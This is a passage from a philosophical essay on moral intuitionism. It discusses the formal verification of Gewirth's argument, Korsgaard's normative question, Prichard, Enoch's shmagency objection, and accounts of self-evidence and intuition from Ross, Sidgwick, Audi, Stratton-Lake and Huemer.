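Arguments like Gewirth's are hard to assess in ordinary prose because a word like "must" can change meaning from one line to the next. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2026), in *Formalisation and Evaluation of Alan Gewirth's Proof*, dealt with this by writing the argument in Isabelle, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows by its rules. They used a logic of obligation and, to handle the argument's first-person viewpoint, added David Kaplan's logic of words like "I" and "here". In Kaplan's logic, "I am here now" is true whenever anyone says it, although nobody has to be where they are. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller treat what an agent must accept about himself as guaranteed in a similar way.

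They took some of their assumptions directly from Gewirth: agents regard their purposes as good, they regard what they need for a good purpose as good, and they need freedom and well-being for every purpose. They also assumed that every agent could have these things and could lack them, because in their logic nothing can be obligatory if it is impossible or bound to happen anyway. This was not enough to prove the conclusion, so they added three further axioms:

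- If it is guaranteed a priori that an agent regards something as good, and the thing is possible, then it is obligatory.
- Being an agent is essential to whatever is one. It follows that anyone who is an agent from his own point of view is an agent from everybody else's.
- If something is obligatory, then it is also obligatory that it be possible. They call this "ought implies ought to can", and it is close to something Gewirth said himself.

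Finally, they defined a right: a person has a right to something if it is obligatory that nobody interferes with their having it.

The reasoning then goes roughly like this. The official is an agent, and by the second axiom he is necessarily one, so he necessarily regards his freedom and well-being as good. By the first axiom, it is obligatory that he have them. By the third, it is obligatory that it be possible for him to have them. Interference would make this impossible, so it is obligatory that nobody interferes, which is what it means for him to have a right.

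Isabelle verified proofs of two versions of the conclusion. In the weaker one, each agent must accept "I have a right to my freedom and well-being." In the stronger one, each agent must accept "*Every* agent has a right to freedom and well-being." Gewirth had said that logic alone could take the argument from "I" to "every agent," and Fuenmayor and Benzmüller stress that their proof does this without assuming any universal moral principle.

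So the argument from these assumptions to Gewirth's principle is valid, and nobody can object that this version hides a fallacy. Another program, Nitpick, found a model in which all the assumptions are true, so they don't contradict one another. The model contains only one individual, though, so it doesn't show whether the assumptions would remain consistent if we added two agents whose needs conflict.

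The computer cannot establish whether the assumptions are true. The main worry is the first added axiom. In the formal version, "good" is labelled with the person whose good it is, but "obligatory" has no label. So the axiom moves from what is good *for the official* to what ought to be, without qualification. This makes it easy to extend his right to everyone. If the things he necessarily values ought to be, so should the things the innocent man necessarily values, and the problem about the life jacket never arises. An egoist will object that dropping the label was cheating. Since the official must regard his freedom as good, perhaps *he* has a reason to protect it, but the axiom goes well beyond that.

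Fuenmayor and Benzmüller say this axiom is the weakest unstated premise they could find that makes the argument work. Without the words "guaranteed a priori", they say, it would be stronger and the proof less credible. It is also the first premise to introduce obligation, as one would expect from Hume's gap between "is" and "ought".

The other assumptions are less central, but some are questionable. People begin as infants and may end in comas, so it is strange to call agency essential to them, unless this means only that nobody can doubt his own agency while he is acting. The formal account of interference is odder, because it holds that someone interferes with a state of affairs *if and only if* it cannot come about. It follows that if a flood makes my survival impossible, somebody has interfered with my survival.

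Gewirth claimed that anyone who rejects his principle contradicts himself. The formal proof shows this only for someone who accepts all of its axioms. Someone could still reject an axiom, and the proof does not show that doing so is self-contradictory.

### Korsgaard's question

The intuitionist may conclude that the derivation failed and that we have to start from moral beliefs after all. Korsgaard (1992), a Kantian, asks in *The Sources of Normativity* what entitles the intuitionist to stop there. She does not accept Gewirth's argument, but she thinks realism fails to answer the question he was addressing.

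Her "normative question" is what justifies the claims that morality makes on us. It becomes urgent when acting morally requires a great sacrifice. The man in Kant's example, who faces execution unless he gives false testimony, may know that morality forbids it, but he wants to know whether he really has to obey. The realist can say only that it is true that he must. A realist who is also an intuitionist thinks this truth is self-evident and has nothing to add.

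Korsgaard considers whether an act could be obligatory because someone with authority has commanded it. If authority is just the power to punish, as Hobbes sometimes suggests, then a criminal who escapes punishment had no obligation to obey the law. If authority comes instead from gratitude or from an agreement, we can ask why people must be grateful or keep agreements. To end this regress, we need an answer that makes it "impossible, unnecessary, or incoherent to ask why again". On Korsgaard's view, the realist sees this need and ends the regress "by fiat", declaring that some acts are obligatory in themselves.

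She compares this with the cosmological argument for the existence of God. That argument says that each thing that might not have existed needs something else to explain why it does, so the explanations must end with a being that exists necessarily, and this being is God. Hume pointed out that even if the argument works, the necessary being could be matter or the sun. And someone who denies that anything exists necessarily will not accept the argument at all. Similarly, the realist assumes that we must do some things, and then concludes that these are the traditional duties he already believed in.

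The comparison is fair to some realists. The regress argument relies on the premise that we have some moral knowledge, and a person who doubts whether he has any obligations won't grant that. But intuitionists don't have to argue this way. Someone who thinks he can see that it is wrong to help execute an honest man is not inferring this from the need to end a regress.

Korsgaard has another argument that applies to him too. She says we believe in moral facts because we are already confident that we have obligations, so we cannot use those facts to restore our confidence once we have lost it. She quotes Clarke, who thought that only extreme stupidity or corruption could make anyone doubt such plain truths, and the contemporary realist Thomas Nagel, who says he is "somewhat handicapped by the fact that I find it self-evident." Their confidence, she points out, does not help someone who has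 doubts.

Korsgaard is right that "it's a fact" will not reassure anyone. I think an intuitionist can concede this, because he does not rely on realism to justify the belief that the testimony would be wrong. On his view, the belief is justified directly, and realism explains what makes it true. Korsgaard asks why confidence should not support morality directly, without relying on metaphysics. The intuitionist answers that justified confidence does, though he then has to say how it differs from Clarke's bluster.

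Parfit, in *Normativity*, replies that Korsgaard and the realists are asking different questions. She describes a moral sceptic as someone who thinks we will stop caring about morality once we see what lies behind it. So when she asks what would "justify" moral claims, Parfit takes her to be asking what would motivate us to act on them. Suppose several people will die unless the sceptic does what morality requires. It matters enormously to them whether anything will motivate him, but realists were trying to answer a separate question, whether he has a reason to save them. Parfit's reading isn't entirely fair to Korsgaard, whose objection to Hobbes depends on distinguishing authority from mere power. But it explains why she thinks an answer could be true and still not address her question.

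### Two kinds of realism

Korsgaard distinguishes two kinds of moral realism. Procedural realism says that there are right and wrong ways to answer moral questions. Substantive realism adds that this is *because* there are moral facts that exist independently of how we answer, and that good ways of answering track those facts. Korsgaard thinks many people confuse the two, and cling to realism because they think the only alternative is that ethics has no right answers. Only a nihilist denies procedural realism, and most of those who accept it can do without independent moral facts.

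Her example of how this could work concerns means and ends. Almost everyone agrees that if I am set on an end, I have a reason to take the means to it, but hardly anyone thinks we discovered this by noticing a special kind of fact. Following Kant, she explains it by what it is to will an end. Someone who merely wishes to be fit can stay on the sofa, but someone who wills it has set himself to bring it about, which includes taking the means. So there is a truth about what he has reason to do, and it comes from the nature of the will. Kant thought that moral requirements come from the will in a similar way.

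Korsgaard thinks the intuitionists' substantive realism mistakes the point of ethics. In her view, we have words like "right" and "reason" because we can step back from our impulses and have to decide what to do, not because we spotted moral entities "wafting by". Her objection differs from Mackie's, which is that such entities would be too strange to exist.

A realist could agree that we have these words because we need to make decisions. We may have words for poisonous mushrooms because we need to decide what to eat, but some mushrooms are poisonous regardless. Korsgaard's alternative also depends on whether anyone can carry out the second half of Kant's plan. It is easy to believe that a person who wills an end is committed to the means, but much harder to show that he is committed to respecting other people. If nobody can show it, procedural realism does not establish that the man facing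 execution must refuse to lie.

### Prichard's dilemma

Prichard thought nobody should try to answer the question "Why should I be moral?" As Korsgaard summarises his argument, any answer is either circular or irrelevant. If I tell you to keep your promise because it is your duty, I have assumed that you should do your duty. If I tell you that keeping it will make you happy, I have given you a reason, but not the reason you *ought* to do it.

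*Does Moral Philosophy Rest on a Mistake?* examines the possible answers in more detail. Someone who finds a promise irksome and learns that keeping it will make him happy may well come to want to keep it, but he has still not learned that he ought to. We might tell him instead that keeping it will produce something good. That implies an obligation only if whatever is good ought to exist, and Prichard thought "ought" applies only to actions. He also thought this answer misdescribes what people believe. If I ask myself why I ought to pay a debt, I will not say it is because the money will bring my creditor comfort.

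Prichard did allow one legitimate use for the question "Why should I?" If someone says I ought to give a certain man a present, I can reasonably ask why, and the answer may be that he once did me a kindness. But this answer only completes the description of the act. Once I see that I would be repaying a kindness, Prichard thought, I either see that I ought to do it or I don't, and no proof will help.

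Korsgaard thinks Prichard treats two different doubts as one. I may doubt whether morality really requires me to give the present, and then it helps to hear about the kindness it would repay. Or I may know that morality requires it and doubt whether I have to do what morality requires. Prichard answers the first doubt and assumes no other remains. He could reply that by "ought" he means what one really has to do, so nobody can know he ought to do something and still wonder whether he has to. Korsgaard accepts that one can use the word this way, but then the doubter will ask whether he ought to do anything at all, and Prichard can only tell him to think again about the particular case.

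Prichard's dilemma also leaves out the kind of answer Gewirth tried to give. Gewirth's official learns that he will contradict himself if he frames the innocent man. This answer doesn't assume that he should be moral or appeal to his happiness. Prichard could still call it irrelevant, since framing an innocent man seems wrong because of what it does to him, not mainly because it makes the official inconsistent. A Gewirthian may reply that the contradiction explains why the official can't reasonably deny the wrong, and that the wrong itself is still the violation of the man's rights. I think this is a good reply, but it depends on the derivation working.

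### Why be an agent?

Suppose the derivation works, and everyone who acts is committed to morality. Korsgaard's question then seems to come up again. In *Agency, shmagency*, Enoch (2006) directs it against constitutivists, who try to ground reasons and obligations in what it is to act or to be an agent. Enoch, a realist, thinks they will need an independent truth about reasons to complete their account.

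A person who makes no attempt to checkmate the other player is not really playing chess. But this gives me no reason to attack your king unless I have a reason to play chess rather than a similar game without that aim. Enoch makes the same point about agency. Even if I can't count as an agent without certain aims or commitments, I can ask why I should be an agent rather than a "shmagent", who is just like an agent but lacks them. Any reason the constitutivist gives me to be an agent must come from something other than agency, and without such a reason I seem free to ignore those aims and commitments.

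Beyleveld replies that Gewirth defines an agent as anyone who pursues purposes voluntarily. The supposed shmagent does this too, so he is an agent. Gewirth claimed that people who reject morality misunderstand what it is to be an agent, not that they stop being agents. If they did stop, no agent could ever act wrongly. And anyone who asks for a reason to do something is already thinking as an agent.

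This deals with the official who says he is a shmagent. But he could instead admit that he cannot help being an agent and that his plan conflicts with a proper understanding of what he is, and then ask why that should stop him. If guards force a prisoner to play chess every day, he cannot get out of the game, but he may still have no reason to win. Beyleveld answers that someone who rejects what agency commits him to implies that he is not an agent, so he cannot coherently ask for a reason to do anything. That may be true, but his being unable to ask for a reason doesn't show that he has one.

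Other constitutivists try to rely less on the fact that nobody can opt out of agency. Matthew Silverstein argues in *The Shmagency Question* (2015) that people have overestimated Enoch's objection because both sides have mistaken where the authority of agency comes from. Hille Paakkunainen argues in *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism* that the nature of agency could give agents reasons to do things even if they had no reason to be agents. Similarly, a mother has good reasons to feed her baby, whether or not she had any reason to become a mother.

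I find this the most promising reply, because it removes the apparent demand in Enoch's question. But the constitutivist must still defend it. We accept that mothers have reasons to feed their babies because we already think that babies matter. If someone says that agents have reasons to avoid misunderstanding their own agency, we will want to know why this matters so much that a man should die for it. Beyleveld thinks there is nothing further to explain, since having a reason just consists in what an agent must accept to understand himself. He notes that Enoch later said he would consider a view of this sort. But this view is a substantive claim about what reasons are, and it does not follow from the fact that people act for purposes. Anyone who believes it needs either another argument or grounds for accepting it without one.

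## Self-evident moral truths

Intuitionists have traditionally said that some moral claims need no argument because they are self-evident. Philosophers use the term more specifically than people do in everyday speech, where calling a claim self-evident is often a way of refusing to discuss it. Since the seventeenth century, philosophers have changed the definition so that intelligent people can doubt a self-evident truth.

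### From Locke to Audi

John Locke wrote in 1689 that a self-evident proposition "carries its own light and evidence with it, and needs no other proof", and that anyone who understands its terms assents to it. Bedke notes that Price also thought people need only understand such a proposition to accept it. This definition is risky for a moral philosopher because one person who understands a proposition but rejects it is enough to show that it is not self-evident. Moore surely understood the idea that a promise counts for something apart from the good it does, but he rejected it, so by this definition the idea is not self-evident.

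Ross thought a self-evident proposition is evident without proof, but only to people who are mature enough and have given it enough attention. The Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad wrote in 1936 that a rational being with enough insight *could* see such a proposition to be true by inspecting it. Neither implied that everyone who understands one will agree with it.

Robert Audi, whose work did much to revive intuitionism, gave the definition that most philosophers now use. As Stratton-Lake (2016), in *Intuition, self-evidence, and understanding*, sets it out, a self-evident proposition is a truth that meets two conditions:

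- Adequately understanding it gives a person enough justification to believe it.
- Anyone who believes it on the basis of that understanding knows it.

Russ Shafer-Landau's version of 2003 adds that the person must be attending to the proposition, and to nothing else.

In Audi's account, understanding a self-evident claim gives someone justification for believing it but no longer compels belief. A man who has read the timetable has justification for believing that the last train has gone, even if he stays on the platform because he hopes it hasn't. Similarly, Moore could have understood Ross's principle and had justification for believing it, yet not believed it. Because Audi counts only truths as self-evident, people can also mistake a compelling but false claim for a self-evident one.

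### Obvious, certain, unprovable

One of Audi's examples of a self-evident truth is that a grandmother can give birth to her own grandchild. Many people reject this at first, but see that it is possible when they think of a woman who carries her daughter's embryo. They only need to see what the sentence allows, not hear of an actual birth. So a self-evident truth need not be obvious. Some obvious truths are not self-evident, such as that a heavy object will fall if you drop it. Someone who had spent her whole life on a spacecraft could understand this sentence and have no reason to believe it.

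Obviousness also varies from person to person, while self-evidence does not. *Rossian Intuitionism without Self-Evidence?* (Kaspar, 2022) compares 2 + 2 = 4 with 5 + 11 + 6 = 9 + 4 + 7 + 2. Most people see at once that the first is true and need a moment for the second, but Kaspar counts the two as equally self-evident.

Certainty is also different from self-evidence. A woman may be certain that she locked her front door because she remembers turning the key, but nobody could know this just by understanding the claim. A self-evident claim can also leave someone unsure. Audi counts it as self-evident that if p entails q, q entails r, r entails s, and s is false, then p is false, but a student might work through this correctly and still have doubts. Price accepted that people may grasp a self-evident truth only dimly.

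Price also thought that nobody can prove a self-evident truth, and Ross once said the same. On Audi's definition, though, such a truth doesn't need a proof but can have one. The student could derive the formula from simpler rules, or believe it because her teacher said so, and it would still be self-evident. So if Gewirth had succeeded in proving that people should respect one another's freedom, an intuitionist could have welcomed his proof while insisting that we knew this already.

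Finally, a person can know a self-evident truth without knowing that it is self-evident. Someone who has never heard of self-evidence can know that if tea is better than coffee, and coffee is better than cocoa, then tea is better than cocoa. A philosopher could know this even while defending a theory on which nothing is self-evident. Kaspar thinks that people who dismiss the idea of self-evidence usually do so because they "don't see the self-evidence" of some moral claim, and he replies that they only need to see that the claim is true.

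### Ross's seven duties

Ross thought that several general moral principles are self-evident. He listed seven kinds of prima facie duty:

- *Fidelity*: keeping promises, including implicit ones, such as the undertaking not to lie that people give when they enter into conversation.
- *Reparation*: making up for wrongs one has done.
- *Gratitude*: returning services that others have done for one.
- *Justice*: preventing or upsetting distributions of happiness that do not match what people deserve.
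- *Beneficence*: making other people more virtuous, more intelligent or happier.
- *Self-improvement*: making oneself more virtuous or more intelligent.
- *Non-maleficence*: not injuring others.

Ross thinks the last of these is stricter than beneficence, since we do not generally think it justifiable to kill one person to keep another alive. This is how he would explain why the surgeon's plan is wrong.

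Ross did not claim his list was complete. He suggested that justice, beneficence and self-improvement fall under a broader duty to produce as much good as possible. Audi has since added duties of liberty and respectfulness. Critics may find such a list untidy, but Ross answered that "loyalty to the facts" was worth more than symmetry, and that philosophers who list several good things, such as knowledge and pleasure, arrive at their lists in the same way.

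Ross apologised for the phrase "prima facie" because it suggests a duty that only appears to exist. Suppose a man has promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose and comes across the victims of an accident on the way. He ought to stop and help. But his promise has not lapsed, so he will feel some compunction about breaking it and should make it up to his friend afterwards. Ross thinks it is self-evident that the promise is a reason to go and that the victims' distress is a reason to stop.

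It is not self-evident that the man ought to stop. Whether an act is right overall depends on everything about it, including effects on other people that nobody can foresee. He also cannot infer the answer from the two duties, since there is no rule for how much each weighs. Ross compared this to judging a poem that is beautiful in some respects and not in others. A reader forms an opinion of the whole without calculating it from the parts. The man can likewise form a considered opinion about what to do, but he takes "a moral risk" whatever he does.

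Ross was therefore certain of his principles but never quite certain of any decision. Many people are surer that the surgeon may not kill the healthy patient than they are of any general principle about injury, and they don't feel that they are taking a risk by letting the patient go home. Ross could reply that they are confident enough to act but don't know that the killing would be wrong. But if unforeseen effects rule out knowledge in this case, they rule it out in every case, and his theory implies that nobody has ever known that a particular act was wrong.

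### Seeing a principle in a case

Ross thought people learn that promises create duties in much the same way as they learn arithmetic. A child finds that two matches and two more make four, and then that the same is true of balls on a wire. On reflection, she sees that it is the nature of two and two to make four, whatever the objects are. Similarly, a person first sees that it would be prima facie right to keep one particular promise, then another, and eventually sees that this is true of any promise as such.

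This differs from the way people learn that swans are white. Someone who has seen a thousand white swans is more confident than someone who has seen ten, but should still be prepared for a black one. Ross thought a few promises could be enough, because they help a person understand the principle rather than provide this kind of evidence for it.

Prichard put more weight on the particular case. In *Does Moral Philosophy Rest on a Mistake?* he argued that we apprehend a particular obligation directly, much as we apprehend that a three-sided figure must have three angles. If someone doubts whether he ought to pay his debts, general reflection won't help him. He has to get into a situation where he owes money, or imagine one vividly, and then consider what he ought to do in it.

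It is hard to see how we can directly apprehend our obligations, as Prichard held, when they conflict. If a man on his way to meet a friend directly apprehends both that he ought to go and that he ought to stop, he seems to have apprehended a falsehood. Prichard replied in a footnote that obligations come in degrees and that the man should ask which is greater. But an obligation that gives way to a greater one is very like what Ross called a prima facie duty. With this adjustment, Prichard and Ross agree that we first see that something about a particular act counts for or against it. Ross added that people come to know general principles by reflecting on such cases, but can have only an opinion about which duty is greatest.

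### Sidgwick's four tests

Sidgwick worried that people often mistake something else for self-evidence. Members of polite society can see at a glance that a remark is rude, just as clearly as they see that an act is wrong, and they do not feel that they need a reason. But the only authority for rules of etiquette is custom. Some of what we call morality might be like this. Sidgwick, in *Methods of Ethics*, therefore set out four conditions that a proposition must meet before we can be as sure as possible that it is self-evident:

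1. Its terms are clear and precise.
2. It still appears self-evident after careful reflection, and does not just express a strong feeling or an opinion that we have heard many times.
3. It is consistent with the other propositions that we accept as self-evident.
4. Other people do not deny it, or at least nobody does whose judgement we have as much reason to trust as our own.

The proposition that promises ought to be kept does well on the fourth test, since hardly anyone denies it. But it is not very clear. Suppose a woman promised her uncle that she would keep his shop open. He has since died, so he cannot release her, and the customers have all moved away. Common sense does not settle whether the promise still binds her. The proposition also seems to fail the third test, because when keeping a promise would take us away from an accident, it conflicts with the proposition that we ought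 to help people in distress.

One could try to repair the rule by adding exceptions, so that promises ought to be kept unless the other person releases us, or has died and would no longer care, or circumstances have changed in some important way, or keeping the promise would do much more harm than breaking it. This version is clearer and causes fewer conflicts, but nobody finds it self-evident, and people will disagree about nearly every clause. Sidgwick thought that everyone accepts all the rules of common-sense morality while they are vague, but that this agreement disappears once they are precise enough to use. As for the second test, he reported that even the simple statement "I ought to keep my promises" was not self-evident to him, "however true" it might be, and seemed to need a justification.

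Sidgwick held as an axiom that, from the point of view of the universe, one person's good matters no more than another's. This allows us to favour one person when we can do more good for them than for someone else. The axiom is clear enough even though it leaves open what is good, just as we can know that adding equals to equals gives equals without knowing what we are adding. Sidgwick found his axiom as evident on reflection as this mathematical one. It is also consistent with the others he accepted, such as that a later time in one's life matters neither more nor less than the present merely because it is later. To show that other people agree, he imagined asking a "plain man" whether it would be right to pursue his own happiness if this meant sacrificing someone else's greater happiness, with no gain to anyone else. He thought the man would say no without hesitation.

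Most people care much more about their own children than about strangers, but Sidgwick thought this was compatible with accepting the axiom, because each of us does the most good by looking after a few people close to us.

From this axiom and his principle that we should aim at good generally, Sidgwick inferred that each of us ought to regard another person's good as much as our own. If happiness is the only good, this conclusion is close to utilitarianism. But Skelton (2010) points out in *On Sidgwick's Demise* that Sidgwick did not think his axioms strictly entailed utilitarianism. The axioms were too abstract to settle by themselves what anyone should do in a particular case.

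An intuitionist does not have to defend common-sense morality. Mill complained that appeals to intuition protect prejudices, but Sidgwick used them to demote most of the moral rules he had grown up with. If a government frames innocent people, someone who accepts only Sidgwick's axioms has a self-evident objection only to the harm this does.

### Did Sidgwick test his own axioms fairly?

Hurka (2014), in *Sidgwick on Consequentialism and Deontology*, argues that he did not. Sidgwick usually took a moral rule to state what we must do all things considered, so he thought two rules contradict each other whenever they conflict. But on Ross's principles, a promise merely counts in favour of one act, and distress in favour of another. Both principles can be true at once, so they pass the third test without any exceptions. It is still unclear what the man should do at the scene of the accident,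 but that is because the duties are hard to weigh.

Hurka then uses this distinction to challenge the axioms. If we read them as claims about what we ought to do *other things being equal*, most people will accept them. Ross did, since he thought it self-evident that we have a prima facie duty to produce as much good as we can. But on this reading a promise may sometimes outweigh the greater good, so utilitarianism does not follow. If we read the axioms as claims about what we ought to do *all things considered*, they do support utilitarianism, but they no longer seem self-evident. For example, a stranger might gain more from one of the plain man's kidneys than the plain man would lose by giving it up. If we asked the plain man whether he would therefore be wrong to keep it, he would probably hesitate.

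This is a strong objection. Sidgwick faulted the rule about promises because people agree with it only while it is vague, and the same seems true of his own principle. He could still say that he doesn't find even Ross's weaker version self-evident, and we can't use the tests to settle that.

Hurka also thinks there is a tension between the tests and Sidgwick's claim that intuitive knowledge is immediate. It takes a good deal of work to examine one's own motives, look for contradictions and find out what other people think. But this need not be a problem if knowing a self-evident truth is different from knowing that it is self-evident. The tests are for the second, and a person who has never carried them out might still have the first. (Whether she could keep it after learning that other thoughtful people disagree is a question about disagreement in general.)

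### How could understanding be enough?

It is fairly easy to see how understanding an analytic truth such as "a vixen is female" can justify us in believing it, since anyone who understands the sentence knows what makes it true. But Ross's principles do not seem to be analytic. "We have a duty to return services" looks like a substantive claim about how to live, and someone who denied it would not seem to have misunderstood the word "service".

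Stratton-Lake argues that understanding a synthetic claim cannot justify believing it. Only evidence can justify believing such a claim, he says, and evidence must make the claim more probable. Our understanding of a claim is not normally evidence for it, since we understand false claims just as well as true ones. He adds that it would be strange to answer "Why do you believe that?" with "Because I understand it."

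If a friend doubts that a grandmother can give birth to her grandchild, we might reply, "Think about what it means." This works because we can then describe a case, and our friend can see that it fits the words. But if someone doubts that we have a duty to return services, describing examples of services won't show that they create such a duty, no matter how many we describe.

Audi has more recently said that an adequate understanding involves directly apprehending whatever makes the proposition true, such as the relations between the concepts in it. This would link understanding to truth. But the explanation then depends mostly on apprehension, and we need to know what that is. Some intuitionists think we apprehend the essences of kinds of act, which is open to the objection that it makes intuition a mysterious faculty.

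The philosopher Sarah McGrath gives the example that it is wrong to encourage children to smoke. Almost everyone finds this obvious, but a person who had never heard that smoking is harmful could understand the claim perfectly and have no justification for believing it. An intuitionist can explain that the claim follows from a self-evident duty not to harm people, together with the fact that smoking is harmful. But the claim that we have this duty is also synthetic, so we still need an answer to Bedke's question about what sets some synthetic claims apart.

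### Moral truths in our concepts

Audi explains self-evidence by saying that one concept in a self-evident proposition contains another. For example, if burning someone with a red-hot poker would cause excruciating pain, that is a moral reason not to do it. He suggests that the concept of a moral reason contains the concept of avoiding causing pain, so anyone who grasps both concepts can see on reflection that an act's causing pain is enough to give a moral reason against it. Philosophers since Kant have usually treated truths based on containment as analytic, but Audi thinks some of them are synthetic.

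Robert Cowan has developed a similar idea. His doctoral thesis, *Intuition, Perception and Emotion* (2012), found serious problems with the view that we can justifiably believe Ross's principles just by understanding them. In 2017 he suggested that anyone who has the concept of a moral reason is already implicitly committed to these principles. English speakers say "three big red buses" and never "red three big buses", although few of them could state the rule. Perhaps Ross merely wrote down principles that we already follow in the same way whenever we treat a promise or an injury as a moral reason.

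In *The Moral Fixed Points* (2014), Terence Cuneo and Shafer-Landau argue that certain moral claims are conceptual truths, and that a set of rules that left them out would not count as a morality for beings like us in a world like ours. Two of their examples are that there is something wrong with slaughtering people for fun, and that there is something wrong with breaking a promise somebody is relying on merely for convenience. They call these claims "moral fixed points", and think that anyone who rejects one has a poor grasp of the concept of wrongness. But they are also non-naturalists, and do not think that these truths are trivial or that the sciences could discover them.

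These proposals would explain why people can argue endlessly about euthanasia while nobody defends recreational slaughter. But Bedke objects that they imply that too many people are conceptually incompetent. Someone who has all the relevant concepts, reflects carefully and is not impaired might still reject the moral intuition you are most confident about. He may be wrong, but he doesn't seem to be making the sort of mistake he would make by denying that vixens are female. Sidgwick spent ten chapters examining common-sense duties before he concluded that they were not self-evident, and it is hard to believe that he lacked the concept of a duty.

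Cowan's version has the best reply to this. People often misdescribe the grammar of their own language, and a philosopher, as could be true of Sidgwick, might similarly follow Ross's principles in everyday life while denying them in his books. But the reply would not apply to someone who gives promises no weight of their own when he decides what to do, and who otherwise talks about right and wrong as we do. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau can avoid some counterexamples by choosing claims that almost nobody rejects. However, error theorists reject even these, because they think nothing is wrong. They seem to understand the concept of wrongness well enough to explain in detail why they think it applies to nothing.

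Another problem would remain even if everyone agreed. We can know what a concept commits us to without knowing whether to accept the commitment. The concept of a witch includes having magical powers, but there are no witches. And in a society of duellists, a man who understood the concept of honour would know that it is dishonourable to refuse a challenge, but he could still wonder whether to fight. If the concept of a moral reason includes Ross's principles, it follows that if there are any moral reasons, promises give us some. A realist also needs to show that there are moral reasons, and understanding the concept does not seem to be enough for that.

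### Keeping the duties without self-evidence

Some philosophers who accept Ross's duties now think that intuitionists should stop calling them self-evident. According to Kaspar, Cowan similarly holds that we lack sufficient reason to believe the principles are self-evident, even if they are built into our concepts.

Kaspar thinks Cowan gave up too easily, partly because he tested the wrong claim. Cowan considered the claim that there is always a moral reason to keep a promise, which other reasons can override but never remove. Kaspar agrees that this is far from evident. He proposes instead, "Keeping promises is right (but in some cases breaking a promise is permitted)", and expects nearly everyone to accept it. They probably would, but a utilitarian could accept it too, because it doesn't imply that a promise still counts for something when we are right to break it. Ross wanted to make that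 point about the man who stops at the accident. Kaspar has made the principle easier to accept by weakening it, which is what Sidgwick complained about.

Kaspar also argues that self-evidence would explain why every known civilisation has approved of keeping promises, and why people change their minds about gay marriage but not about lying. It might explain both, but a society in which nobody could rely on anyone's word would not last long, so we would expect agreement about keeping promises whether or not the principle was self-evident.

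Stratton-Lake's solution is to replace understanding with intuition as the source of justification. By an intuition he means a state in which a proposition is presented to the mind as true, and he thinks that such a state, unlike understanding, can be evidence. He first redefines a self-evident proposition as a truth that we can justifiably believe, and know, on the basis of a clear intuition alone. He then points out that since the intuition now provides all the justification, we lose nothing by dropping the word "self-evident".

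Stratton-Lake thinks an intuition justifies believing a proposition only if the proposition seems true at least partly because the person understands it. If a brain implant made a proposition seem true to someone who barely understood it, he thinks she would have no more justification for believing it than before. On this view, we have the same kind of support for believing that pleasure is better than agony as for believing that the bystander may pull the lever in the switch case. Stratton-Lake says he knows the first claim, but that his intuition about the second justifies only belief.

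## Intuitions as ways things seem

For Stratton-Lake, an intuition justifies a claim only when the claim seems true partly because the person understands it. Michael Huemer requires less. On his view, we may start from whatever seems true to us, in ethics as in everything else, and drop it if we find a reason to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Intuitionism in Ethics*, he and Enoch reject talk of self-evident moral propositions but still treat intuitions as basic evidence. Besong (2014), in *The Prudent Conscience View*, says that accounts based on moral seemings have become increasingly popular. In his dissertation, *Moral intuitionism, disagreement, and the prudent conscience*, however, he describes the most popular version as one that still relies on self-evidence, counting only "self-evidential" seemings.

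### Seeming and believing

The Müller-Lyer illusion consists of two lines of equal length, one with an ordinary arrowhead at each end and the other with arrowheads that point inwards. The second line looks longer. If you measure the lines, you stop believing that it is longer, but it still looks longer. So something's seeming true to you is a different state from your believing it.

Seemings, which Huemer calls appearances, need not involve the senses. You may seem to remember a conversation, or seem to have a headache. It may also seem to you, when you think about it, that nothing could be red all over and green all over at once. Huemer calls this last kind an intellectual appearance. An intuition is an *initial* intellectual appearance. Something seems true to you when you think about it, and this does not depend on your inferring it from other beliefs. If what seems true is evaluative,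 the intuition is ethical.

In *Moral Knowledge*, Huemer counts these claims as intuitive:

- Enjoyment is better than suffering.
- Punishing a person for a crime he did not commit is unjust.
- If A is better than B, and B than C, then A is better than C.

He does not count these, even for people who believe them:

- Abortion is wrong.
- The United States was wrong to invade Iraq in 2003.
- The United States should privatise Social Security.

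It may seem to someone, quite vividly, that the invasion of Iraq was wrong, but this depends on her beliefs about how many people died and whether Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Her intuition is that killing people is prima facie wrong, which seems true to her independently of those beliefs.

It is harder to tell whether the view that abortion is wrong is an intuition. A few pages later, Huemer imagines somebody who "reports an intuition that abortion is wrong" and explains how to test it. If her view depends on a belief about when a person's life begins, it is not an intuition in his sense, but she may have formed that belief years ago and no longer notice it. People can therefore be wrong about which of their moral views are intuitions.

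Huemer's best evidence that intuitions aren't just beliefs we already hold comes from consequentialists, who think the right act is always the one with the best results. They have to say that the surgeon in the transplant case should kill the healthy patient if that would do the most good. Yet they admit that it seems wrong, much as the second line still looks longer to someone who has measured it. Most other people struggle to explain why they judge the switch case differently, so they are unlikely to be applying a theory they already had. Huemer needs intuitions to be independent of our moral beliefs because otherwise we couldn't use them to choose between moral theories.

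Huemer doesn't treat all intuitions as equally good. If the side track held only a pile of sand, everyone would say that the bystander should pull the lever, and they would have more justification for saying so than when pulling it would kill someone. He also gives more weight to intuitions that are widely shared, have simple contents, or leave less room for bias.

### Appearances or inclinations?

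In a friendly review of Huemer's *Ethical Intuitionism* that shares the book's title, McNaughton (2006) doubts that we need intellectual seemings as well as beliefs. The moon looks a certain way when it seems bigger near the horizon, but there is no way that a correct sum looks. Saying that the sum "seems right" just means that one is inclined to believe it, and someone who finds a mistake in it will stop saying so. Timothy Williamson, quoted in Lenman's *Ethics and Perception* (2019), has a similar worry. When we see that something is so, we also see shapes, sizes and colours, but when something seems true on reflection, often little else appears to us.

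McNaughton would therefore conserve beliefs rather than appearances. He says that if we are inclined to believe something, we are justified in believing it unless we find evidence against it.

Some intellectual seemings, however, survive the discovery of a mistake. Logicians know it is false that for any condition there is a set of exactly the things that meet it, yet this principle still seems true to many of them. It fails for the condition of being a set that is not a member of itself, because a set of all such sets would be a member of itself if and only if it were not. McNaughton can accept that such seemings persist, since he allows that a claim may stay attractive after we have rejected it, but then inclinations as he describes them behave very much like Huemer's seemings.

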